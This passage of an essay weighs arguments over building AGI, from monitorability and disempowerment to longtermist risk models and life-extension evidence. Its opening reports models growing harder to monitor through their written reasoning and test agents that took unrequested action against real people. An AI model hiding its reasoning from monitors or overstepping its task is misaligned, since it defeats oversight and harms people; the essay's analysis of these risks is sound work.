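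OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain the trend. It measures how well models solve problems without writing anything down, and how well they can control what they write. Models that are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning silently. Training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, can make models better at controlling their visible reasoning. Both measures are imperfect, but OpenAI concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

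Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, raises the possibility that the newest systems could become safer and harder to monitor at the same time. That would make their safety harder to judge, because developers rely partly on how often they catch a model misbehaving. If misbehavior becomes harder to detect, developers may catch fewer cases only because they are missing more.

Some AI agents have already gone beyond their instructions. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during a test of hacking skills, without being asked to. Other organisations have had similar incidents. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began to monitor tests as they run. It has since resumed most of the paused tests.

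This evidence supports Yudkowsky and Soares's premise that developers do not reliably control what they build. It also counts against Bostrom's plan to pause late, which relies on people being able to examine a finished AGI and trust what they find. It is weaker evidence that AIs develop alien goals, because an agent that oversteps in a hacking test may only be taking its assigned task too far. AISI was also able to correct its mistake, as engineers normally do, although Yudkowsky and Soares would point out that the agents were too weak to prevent the correction.

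### When nobody needs people

Kulveit, who criticised Bostrom's paper on LessWrong, fears that people could lose control of their future even if every AI did what its owner asked and none tried to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen.

Kulveit and his co-authors argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these systems need people. Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies produce what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because companies need their work. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend the vote. We easily overlook this dependence because every society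 so far has had it.

AGI could end human control of companies and governments through competition. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that let faster and cheaper AI make decisions, and a country that kept people in charge would fall behind its rivals. The change might seem beneficial for years. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last. Citizens who waited for wages to fall before acting would therefore act late.

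Culture could drift in a similar way. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which has limited the harm ideologies can do. If AIs created ideas and passed them on to one another, a harmful ideology could spread without human followers, so it could survive even if it ruined them.

If governments responded by taxing the AI companies and sharing out the money, people would depend for their income on a state that no longer depended on them, which is the petrostate Binder warned of. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion. The checks that society relies on might therefore fail together, because each institution could be used to weaken the others.

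In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but have no real say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop supplying what people need to live. Kulveit and his co-authors think the worse outcome could end in extinction, and they would count even the milder one as an enormous loss of human potential.

Even if AGI stays under human control, a few people might use it to seize power. Amodei treats this as a separate danger, in which a dictator or a rogue company dominates the world. Tyrants have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order or join a revolt. An army of machines built to obey would do neither. Progress in alignment could make this danger worse if it only makes AI obey its owner. Developers could instead train AI to refuse unlawful orders, but then they would decide which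 orders it refuses.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario for combining a gradual loss of human influence with uninterrupted progress in AI. That combination is questionable because mass unemployment might cause unrest or political action that slowed AI progress. People could also protect themselves while companies still need their work, for example by acquiring shares in the automated economy and writing strong rights into law. AI could help them too, since a poor tenant with a legal adviser as good as her landlord's would have more power than she has now.

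People who lose their economic usefulness don't always lose their political rights. Pensioners produce little, yet governments still court their votes. Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil, and it has remained one. But pensioners have working relatives who vote, and Norway still needs most of its adults to work. No country has yet tried to remain a democracy when it needs almost no one to work.

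Rulers would almost certainly find it easier to ignore people they didn't need. It is less certain that they would all do so permanently, and less certain still that this would lead to extinction. How bad it would be to be ignored but survive depends on what one values. Long, comfortable lives with no say in anything might score very well in a model such as Bostrom's, which counts years of life and how good they are, but anyone who thinks self-government matters for its own sake would call that outcome a disaster.

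### Whether intelligence endangers its possessors

David Klotz goes further in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, arguing that even a well-aligned AGI would be dangerous because general intelligence is itself dangerous. He notes that horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years and cyanobacteria, a kind of microbe, perhaps three billion, all without general intelligence. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy itself with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. When an asteroid wiped out most dinosaurs, the animals that survived tended to be small and able to eat many kinds of food, and researchers do not list intelligence among the reasons they survived. Klotz also cites evidence that mammals with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction, partly because they have longer pregnancies and fewer young.

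From this he derives an "existential risk paradox". General intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy that creates threats to the whole species using it, because any power to change the world can also do harm that nobody foresaw. He concludes that the value of general intelligence is an open question and that AGI's builders should have to show that the risks are manageable.

The evidence from evolution is weaker than it looks. Klotz admits that he is comparing humans with survivors, and that many other lineages without intelligence have died out. He is also comparing one species, *Homo sapiens*, with horseshoe crabs, a group that has included many species over time. A fairer comparison is with the typical species, which lasts about a million years according to Ord. By that measure, it is too early to say whether humans have done well or badly. Humans are also the only generally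 intelligent species available to study, and they are still alive. Cyanobacteria, one of Klotz's own examples, may be an exception to the paradox, because they filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life at the time.

The step from evolution to AGI is weaker still. Large-brained mammals are vulnerable mainly because of pregnancy, which does not apply to computers. More importantly, Klotz measures success by how long a species survives, while the question about AGI is whether people would survive it. An AGI that cured cancer and then broke down would fail by the evolutionary standard but be a great success for us. Humans also already have general intelligence and the weapons that came with it, so the question is whether adding AGI would raise or lower the danger. It might lower it by detecting new diseases or deflecting an asteroid. Klotz calls this the most compelling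 objection, but he answers that intelligence has so far created such dangers faster than it has provided ways to prevent them.

That answer is the best part of his case, and it depends little on his point about horseshoe crabs. Even if alignment were solved, an obedient AGI could invent a weapon because someone asked for it, or a useful technology with a fatal side effect.

### AI without AGI

If most of AGI's benefits are available in a safer way, even a moderate risk could make building it a mistake. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes this case in *Keep The Future Human* (2025). He runs the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of technology, and wants governments to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and keep AI as a human tool.

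Aguirre defines AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the danger comes from combining all three. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human but does nothing else. A general assistant that answers questions but leaves every decision to its user lacks autonomy. Aguirre would let companies build systems that are strong in one or two of these respects, but not all three.

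To enforce this, he proposes that governments track advanced chips and limit each AI to 10²⁷ calculations for training and 10²⁰ a second for running. Developers would be strictly liable for harm done by systems that combined all three properties, and riskier systems would have to meet tougher safety standards. Within those limits he wants powerful tools for science, medicine and education, and for helping people check facts, make forecasts and reach agreements.

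The specialised tool RFdiffusion did better than GPT-6.2 in the rough comparison of protein designs, which is some evidence that such tools can match a general system. But tools that need a person at every important step can go only as fast as the people using them, the same limit that held back software releases. The century of progress in a decade that Amodei describes depends on AI that does most of a biologist's work by itself. People with only specialised tools might still cure many diseases, but probably more slowly than they would with a well-behaved AGI.

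The line between tools and AGI would also be hard to enforce. Programmers can give a general assistant autonomy by letting it run its own commands and check its own results, and companies already sell agents that work this way. More autonomy saves people time, so developers would keep pushing against the limit. Better algorithms would let them do more with the same computation, so governments would have to keep lowering the caps on computation. Countries would need to inspect one another's datacenters, and the attempt could go wrong in some of the ways Bostrom lists for a pause. Tools carry risks too. A specialised biology program could help someone design a disease, and a government could use tools short of AGI to watch its citizens.

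Still, tools can change the decision even if they achieve much less than AGI would. In the earlier example with invented numbers, building AGI was better than never building it if the chance of success was above 40%. If tools raised the value of the world without AGI from 40 to 70, that chance would have to be above 70%. Tools would matter even to someone who cared only about living longer, because the pause Bostrom finds best gets longer if doctors can stop ageing without AGI.

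## The case for giving immortality and space settlement little weight

We would lose much less by giving up AGI for safer tools if immortality and a settled universe counted for little. People have different reasons for giving them little weight. Some object to how promises of paradise affect politics now. Others doubt that anyone can foresee the far future well enough for it to outweigh the present, or reject any calculation in which a tiny chance of a vast good outweighs a certain good. Critics often treat these arguments as one, although a person can accept any of them and reject the rest.

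### Promises of paradise

The political argument comes mainly from *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Gebru and the philosopher Torres. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements overlap, and many of their members hope that technology will remake human beings and carry minds into space. Gebru and Torres trace this outlook to the eugenics movement of twentieth-century Britain and America, and argue that the prejudices of eugenics survive among the people building AGI. They think the result is AI that harms marginalised groups and concentrates power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps its makers avoid blame. They want researchers to build AI for defined tasks instead of AGI, which is close to what Aguirre proposes.

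In the 2023 Truthdig essay *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres gives an example of present harm. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, yet a company it hired paid Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour to sift through descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, which left some traumatised. Torres also asks who the paradise is for, and finds almost nothing in this literature about what Muslims or disabled people, for example, might want from the future.

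Torres's deeper objection is that a large enough prize can seem to justify mass death. When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough must survive to rebuild, because then there would still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". The prize can also make refusing to build AGI look like a disaster. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's claim that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres replies that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want a superintelligence to take over, whatever the promised benefits.

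Adam Becker makes a related argument in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025), that faith in an "immortal future in space" lets people wish away difficult problems they would have to face if they accepted physical limits. The political scientist Farrell reviews the book in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (2026) and compares AI's prophets to the alchemists, who also promised endless youth and riches. The emperor Rudolf II squandered his realm's money on their search for the philosopher's stone.

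Some of the promises deserve little weight. In June 2025 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, claimed that AGI would let people colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030" (Wilkins, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*). A craft that left in 2030 at a tenth of the speed of light, more than a hundred times faster than any spacecraft so far, would reach the nearest star in about 2072. Even Amodei dislikes how some heads of AI companies talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thinks it is dangerous to see practical goals "in essentially religious terms".

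All this is a good reason to distrust the people who make the promises, since many of them gain money and power when others believe them. But it doesn't show that the promises are false, or that keeping them would be bad. The alchemists failed because they were wrong about chemistry, and the money Rudolf wasted isn't evidence for or against their claims. Physicists have since made minute amounts of gold from other metals, at great expense. The vision also doesn't always serve the companies. Yudkowsky shares much of it and wants to stop them, and Torres accepts that the same ideas drive both the race and the backlash.

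The argument does show that pursuing AGI causes harms even if the promises are true. Some of these harms have ordinary remedies, since a company can pay and protect its workers whether or not anyone builds AGI. Concentrated power is harder to undo, because AGI might remove people's means of resisting that power.

In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave (2026) argues that averting an apocalypse is not enough, because if AGI is going to transform society, we must decide which transformations we want. Drawing on the turmoil of the twentieth century, he proposes a "pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope", in which AGI helps to establish the conditions for human flourishing. Establishing conditions such as health and security is more modest than designing a finished paradise, because they are useful to people who disagree about how to live. A utopian of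 this kind could welcome longer lives for those who want them without asking anyone to suffer now so that humanity can settle other galaxies.

Gebru and Torres would probably distrust the platform that published Cave's essay, the DeepMind Institute, which researchers at Google and Google DeepMind started, although its essays do not represent Google's official view. A larger difficulty is that we can't use humility to work out how much a one in ten chance of a much longer life is worth. For that we need to know how likely the benefits are and how long they would last.

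### If every century is dangerous

In arguing for safety, Bostrom assumed that the future would last a billion years and concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth a delay of ten million years. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think extinction is likely are not justified in assuming such a long future.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives that century and all those before it, so the expected value of the future is

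V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk of extinction per century (r) is 10%, the expected value of the future (V) is nine times the value of one century (v). Humanity can expect nine more full centuries, or about ten if we count the one in which it dies out. Its chance of lasting 100 centuries is about one in 38,000.

If people remove all the risk from this century but it returns to 10% in the next, the expected future grows only from nine centuries to ten. Cutting this century's risk from 10% to 9% adds a tenth of that gain, or about ten years, compared with Bostrom's ten million.

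| Risk of extinction in every century | Expected future | Worth of cutting this century's risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 centuries | 5 years |
| 10% | 9 centuries | 10 years |
| 2% | 49 centuries | 50 years |
| 1% | 99 centuries | 100 years |

Oddly, the more dangerous people think the world is, the less they should expect to gain by making it safer for a while, because humanity would survive one danger and then face the next.

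Thorstad tests whether this conclusion holds for a growing civilisation. He starts with a risk of 20% a century and cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. If each century is worth one unit more than the last, the cut is worth half a present century. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 present centuries. A civilisation spreading through space at a steady speed would grow roughly with the cube of time, which makes the cut worth about 60, a large value but not an astronomical one. But if digital minds suddenly multiplied the population a trillion times within a few centuries, even a short future would be enormously valuable. The argument therefore works better against a slow spread of ordinary people than against Bostrom's higher estimate.

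The most promising reply is that we live in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon become very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Both can expect long and happy lives if they survive. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

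The table gives his results for humanity, again for a cut in this century's risk from 20% to 18%. The values are in present centuries.

| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far or so soon. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would give each of their governments at most twenty times as many people to protect. Thorstad thinks this would make those governments at most twenty times as concerned about safety.

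Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people grow richer, more consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can push asteroids away from the Earth can also push them towards it. Each country would also prefer to leave the spending on safety to others.

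Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk. This possibility is the most important one for a decision about AGI, though such an authority would be uncomfortably close to the permanent dictatorship that opponents of AGI fear. If aligned AGI would make later centuries safe, it matters enormously whether its launch goes well. But if AGI would only add one more danger to each of those centuries, a civilisation spread across the galaxies is too unlikely to deserve much weight.

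Reducing this century's risk can be worth a lot even if the danger will probably persist. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger will pass after two centuries, leaving a risk of 0.01%, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20% forever. The same cut in this century's risk is then worth 0.1 × 160 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 16 centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. To conclude that safety has little value, Thorstad must be nearly certain that the danger will persist, which is much harder to defend than doubt about whether it will pass.

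The 10% figure is uncertain. It is close to the 0.1% a year that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed, which Yew-Kwang Ng, also an economist, considers at least ten times too high. A risk of 0.1% a year gives an expected future of 1,000 years, and a risk of 0.01% gives 10,000. Someone who finds the two risks equally believable should expect the average, 5,500 years, and most of that average comes from the longer future.

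Even if the risk stays at 10% per century, future people account for most of the value of reducing it. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth ten years of life for the whole world, or about 80 billion years in total. Only a little over 3 billion of those years come from saving people now alive, if each has 40 years left. Thorstad's argument removes the astronomical numbers, but on the impersonal view there is still good reason to delay AGI for safety.

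### How fast our influence fades

A long future would matter less if nothing we did now could predictably change it. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney examines this worry by comparing two ways a charity could spend $1 million. One is to fund public health programmes in poor countries, which would produce about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in good health. The other is to fund work to lower the risk of human extinction.

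He estimates the effect of the second gift very cautiously. He assumes that if everyone worked only on humanity's survival for the next thousand years, the chance of humanity surviving that period would rise by one percentage point. That would be about 10¹⁶ hours of work. The gift pays for 20,000 hours, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion.

The benefit may not last. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the gift saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place, so that saving humanity made less difference than it seemed. Tarsney combines both kinds of event into a yearly rate, r, and the chance that neither has happened after t years is e^(−rt). If people stay on Earth and live six billion good years between them every year, the expected benefit is

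2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ ÷ r = 0.00012/r QALYs.

This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below about 0.000000012, or one such event every 80 million years. Almost nobody could be confident that r is that low, so on these assumptions the money should go to public health.

Space settlement makes the benefit very sensitive to r. Tarsney supposes that settlers set out in a thousand years, travel at a tenth of the speed of light and put 300 million people around an average star. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, and summing t³e^(−rt) over all future years gives 6/r⁴. Reducing r to a tenth of its value therefore makes the benefit ten thousand times larger.

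| Yearly rate of events that cancel the benefit | Value of the safety gift, where the public health gift is worth 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 7,400 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million |

A risk of 10% a century corresponds to the first row, where public health does about 3,000 times as much good as the safety gift. At a rate of one event in 100,000 years, the safety gift does much more good, and nearly all its benefit arrives within the next two million years. If Tarsney is right, people can care about the long term without relying on guesses about what will happen billions of years from now.

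Nobody knows r, so Tarsney asks how much doubt the sceptic can reasonably have. He thinks anyone should give at least a one in a thousand chance to space settlement, if humanity survives the next thousand years, and at least another one in a thousand to r being as low as one event in a million years. The chance of both is only one in a million, but the safety gift would then do 47 million times as much good as the other, so its expected value is still 47 times as high. Adding a one in a million chance of Bostrom's digital minds raises this to about 160 billion times.

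Uncertainty about the far future doesn't reduce its expected value as much as one might think, and can even increase it. But these results depend on scenarios that Tarsney concedes are extremely unlikely, and others could assign them very different probabilities. An anonymous reviewer suggested that the chance of digital minds on the scale these scenarios assume might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, in which case they would add practically nothing to the expected value.

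Much of this difficulty disappears for AGI. The smallest number in Tarsney's calculation is the effect of a $1 million gift on the chance of extinction. A government deciding whether to allow a launch might change that chance by a whole percentage point, 500 billion times as much. It would still have to guess whether anyone will settle space, but its own influence would not be in doubt.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

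Torres uses a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging against people who say we should worry about AGI however unlikely disaster is. In this problem, a stranger says he will torture trillions of people in a parallel universe unless you give him $5. He is almost certainly lying, but if there is any chance that he isn't, and the number of victims is large enough, paying him has a higher expected value than walking away. Torres points out that by the same reasoning, you would have a reason never to sneeze again if someone warned you that your next sneeze would blow up the universe.

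Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that any chance of a prize, however small, outweighs a sure good when the prize is large enough. Maximising expected value is fanatical if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be.

The best reason to ignore very small chances is that nobody can estimate them. We could never determine from evidence whether the stranger's story has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²⁵, yet the difference changes the expected value by a factor of ten billion. People who reason this way are also easy to exploit, since they side with whoever claims the largest stakes. Tarsney suggests a rough test for whether a decision depends on such chances, which is to remove the best and worst outcomes, starting with the most extreme, and see how much probability has to go before the choice changes. For his two gifts, that amount might be 10⁻¹⁸ or less on one set of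 beliefs and 10⁻⁸ or more on another.

But a rule that ignores small chances has serious drawbacks. A 20-mile drive in the United States carries roughly a one in four million chance of death, and wearing a seat belt is still sensible. Small risks also add up. A person who ignored every risk of death below one in a million could take a million separate risks of one in two million, which together would give them a 39% chance of being killed.

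Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas find a more general problem in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Imagine that you are dying tonight and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. That seems a good trade. He then offers a hundred years for another 0.1% cut in your chances, and keeps offering ten times as many years for the same cut. After 700 trades you have about an even chance of 10⁷⁰⁰ years. After 50,000 trades the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but your chance of surviving the night is less than one in 10²¹.

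Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must accept one of three results. If you should accept every trade, you end up giving up a sure year of life for a ticket that will almost certainly give you nothing. If you should stop somewhere, you must at that point refuse ten times as much life to avoid a tiny extra risk. If each trade is an improvement but the last ticket is still worse than the first, "better than" no longer puts your options in order, and someone could lead you through a series of improvements back to the ticket you started with.

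For a person's own life, stopping seems the least bad option. Extra years may become less valuable until they add almost nothing, and at a 3% discount rate an endless life is worth only about 33 present years. A similar limit on the value of other people's lives is much harder to accept, because it would mean that once enough people had lived well, saving another billion would hardly matter. The devil's tickets therefore give a better reason to limit the weight of immortality than that of a settled universe.

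Hayden Wilkinson points out in *In Defence of Fanaticism* that a ceiling on the value of all lives also has strange effects on ordinary choices. If each good life adds less than the one before, the value of saving someone today depends on how many good lives there have already been. A donor choosing between a sure rescue and a risky but larger one might have to find out how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism, though hard to believe, may be easier to accept than its alternatives.

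Tarsney has looked for a compromise that lets people ignore small chances in some cases. The more uncertain they are about things their choice does not affect, such as how much good there is elsewhere in the universe, the less free they are to depart from expected value. He thinks this uncertainty is probably great enough that people should usually prioritize reducing existential risk when that has the higher expected value, but he calls such cases borderline.

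These puzzles don't justify ignoring a benefit that has a 10% chance of arriving. A surgeon who dismissed a 10% chance of saving a patient would be negligent, and people who avoid fanaticism ignore only much smaller probabilities. If AGI has a 10% chance of ending ageing, the decision should count that benefit at a tenth of its value. The objection has more force against Bostrom's 10²⁹ lives a second, which require space settlement, computers with experiences and a stable civilisation. Yet if each of these three conditions had an independent 10% chance, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand, which is still much higher than the chance that the mugger's story is true.

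### Longer lives for people now alive

Someone who gives no weight to the far future may still want to live to 150, and want her parents to as well. Thorstad and Tarsney ask what we can do for people who may exist thousands of years from now, whereas treatments for ageing would benefit people alive today. We could also find out within decades whether the treatments worked. The political argument still applies, because the rich might get the treatments first, or a company might use hopes for a treatment to excuse other harm.

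A dangerous future would shorten these lives too, but that hardly changes Bostrom's conclusions. If each century carried a 10% risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone, the average life after a successful launch would fall from 1,400 years to about 570. If people must launch now or never, the highest risk at which launching still raises life expectancy falls only from 97% to 93%. If they can wait while safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, the risk below which launching is better than waiting falls from 18.6% to about 18%.

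Ignoring all future generations while still counting longer lives strengthens the case for developing AGI quickly, because the best waits reached decades only out of concern for those generations. People who give space settlement little weight may not like this conclusion.

Critics who want AGI to come slowly have a reason to keep caring about future people on Earth, even if they give no weight to settling other galaxies. They can also question whether AGI would add centuries to anyone's life, since Bostrom's case for haste is much weaker if AGI would add only a couple of decades.

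## Whether AGI could make people live much longer

Medicine could lengthen lives by curing the diseases of old age, by slowing ageing or by reversing it. Even excellent cures would probably add only a couple of decades. Anyone who is no longer young would need ageing to be reversed to reach Bostrom's 1,400 years.

### Why cures add so few years

According to *Hacking Aging*, an adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so an 80-year-old is roughly 32 times as likely to die within a year as a 40-year-old. If doctors could prevent half of all deaths at every age, everyone would have the death rate of someone eight years younger, and people would live a little under eight years longer.

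Curing a single disease does much less, because a patient who escapes one soon gets another. Ending all cardiovascular disease would add only 2.87 years, according to *The Rationale for Delaying Aging and the Prevention of Age-Related Diseases*, and *Extracellular Matrix Dynamics as an Emerging yet Understudied Hallmark of Aging* gives about 2.2 years for cancer. Eliminating all ageing-related diseases would raise global life expectancy by 17.4 years, to more than 90, according to *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*, which groups diseases by the age at which they do most harm. Old people would still die of infections and other illnesses that do most of their harm earlier in life.

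Ageing seems to be a process that underlies the diseases. *The rate by which mortality increase with age is the same* covers everyone in Sweden born between 1927 and 1930. People who had a heart attack or diabetes had the death rate of someone five to seven years older, but their risk then rose with age at the same pace as everyone else's. Deaths from heart disease and from cancer also both rise by about 10% with each year of age, according to *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death*.

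In a simple model, how long people live depends heavily on how fast their risk of dying rises with age. The model assumes that a 40-year-old has a 0.2% chance of dying within a year and that this risk doubles every eight years.

| What medicine achieves | Years left at 40 | Years left at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 38 | 8 |
| Prevents half of deaths at every age | 45 | 13 |
| Prevents nine in ten deaths at every age | 64 | 26 |
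| Slows ageing to half its present speed | 61 | 10 |
| Stops ageing | 500 | 16 |
| Gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good | 1,400 | 1,400 |

The last row is Bostrom's figure, 1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400. He considers it conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and suicides that kill young people.

Stopping ageing would greatly increase a 40-year-old's life expectancy, but it would only double the few years an 80-year-old has left, and very good cures would add more than that. To live much longer, old people would need their ageing reversed repeatedly. A treatment that took people from 60 back to 40 every twenty years would give a 40-year-old about 190 more years, a gain limited by the dangers of late middle age, which would return in every cycle.

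Biologists know of no law that rules out people living much longer. *Hacking Aging* points out that in some species the risk of death stays level for long periods or even falls with age. Nobody has yet achieved this in humans.

### The slowing rise in life expectancy

In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher at the University of Illinois Chicago, predicted that life expectancy would level off at around 85. In 2024 he and his colleagues checked the prediction against death rates from 1990 to 2019 in eight of the longest-lived countries, including Japan, Sweden and Spain, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by only six and a half years, according to the university's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. That is about 2.2 years a decade, compared with about three for most of the twentieth century.

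Gains in life expectancy slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that even in Hong Kong, which has the longest-lived population, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 are expected to reach 100. Another team applied six forecasting methods to 23 rich countries and found that no generation born between 1939 and 2000 will live to 100 on average. La Follette School of Public Affairs' *New research reveals longevity gains slowing, life expectancy of 100 unlikely* explains that the rapid gains of the early twentieth century came largely from keeping small children alive. So few children now die in these countries that saving more of them cannot produce such rapid gains again.

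Olshansky's paper calls radical life extension "implausible" in this century. He uses the term for life expectancy that keeps rising by about three years a decade, far less than the centuries Bostrom has in mind. His data are good evidence that treating one disease after another can add few more years to life expectancy, and AI that only found more treatments of that kind would run into the same limit. But the data can't show what a treatment for ageing would do, because nobody studied had received one. Olshansky calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and makes the same exception for treatments of ageing.

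Aubrey de Grey, who heads a longevity research foundation, complains in *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* that the paper's title still dismisses such breakthroughs without giving a reason. His complaint about the title is fair, but it doesn't make a breakthrough more likely, and the longest human life on record is still Jeanne Calment's 122 years. The biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to live to 150 was already alive. Austad thinks the new data change nothing, because both men knew from the start that he could win only if researchers learned to treat ageing, probably by the middle of the century.

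### Amodei's forecast of 150 years

Amodei hopes powerful AI will bring a century of biological progress in five to ten years, and he thinks this could include doubling the human lifespan to 150. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so he considers a second doubling "on trend". He adds that drugs already increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years, so humans can't be at a theoretical limit.

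He put the point more cautiously at Davos in January 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. He argued that if someone believes that medicine would double lifespans in a hundred years, and that AI can do a century's work in biology in five to ten years, then a doubling that soon is "not at all crazy".

The trend is the weakest of Amodei's reasons. He acknowledges that the last doubling came mostly from preventing early deaths and that the next would need quite different methods. In the simple model above, for people who reach 40 to live to 150 on average, medicine would have to prevent about 99.8% of deaths at every later age or slow ageing to a fifth of its present speed.

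The animal evidence is better, because it concerns ageing itself. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, notes that restricted diets and the drug rapamycin postpone many diseases at once in animals and so lengthen even the longest lives, which ordinary medicine has not done for people. But the rat results fall well short of a doubling. The same proportional increase would raise the human average from 75 to between 94 and 113. The effects may also be smaller in animals that live longer. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* reports that silencing one gene can nearly double a worm's life, and by Amodei's figures no drug does as much for a rat. The turtles show that an animal with a backbone can live two centuries, but they evolved to do so, and nobody knows how to make a human body as durable.

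Amodei also suggests that people who live to 150 might reach "escape velocity", meaning that new treatments would keep arriving before the old ones wore off. That would require medicine to add more than one year of life expectancy every year. Since 1990, life expectancy in the longest-lived countries has risen by less than a quarter of a year per year.

*Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) begins its case for taking much longer lives seriously with a radio debate between the ageing researcher David Sinclair and the bioethicist Leon Kass. Sinclair thought medicine could add only a modest amount to the human lifespan, perhaps 30%. Kass replied that a modest success often leads to much larger ones, and de Grey agreed. This is certainly possible, since people who gain thirty years have thirty more years in which researchers might help them. But each new treatment would have to deal with the damage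 that earlier ones had left, which might well be harder to repair. Amodei himself says biology may not allow these larger gains.

### Trials, measures and billions of patients

Amodei argues that drugs which work very well get through trials quickly, but this is much less true of a drug that slows ageing, because the treated and untreated groups start with the same risk of death and their risks take years to diverge. Suppose an extremely powerful drug halved the speed of ageing in people of 65. On the same assumptions as the table, a five-year trial would need about 25,000 people to have an 80% chance of showing that the drug prevented deaths. A ten-year trial would need about 2,500, and a fifteen-year trial about 600.

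Reversing aging would be easier to test. If a treatment gave 80-year-olds the death rate of 60-year-olds, a trial with 400 people could show the effect within a year. Doctors would still have to watch for cancers and other harm that appeared later, so even a very strong result would not show that the treatment was safe to give to everyone right away.

Researchers could avoid some of the waiting if they had an accepted measure of ageing, such as a blood test that showed within months whether a treatment was working. Amodei guesses that this may be the most important thing they lack, and he stresses that it must stay accurate when people try to improve their scores. A drug might improve a blood test without slowing ageing, just as dyeing grey hair doesn't make anyone younger. To rule this out, researchers have to check that people whose scores improve also live longer. AI could search old health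 records for promising measures, but almost all of those records come from people who had never been treated for ageing.

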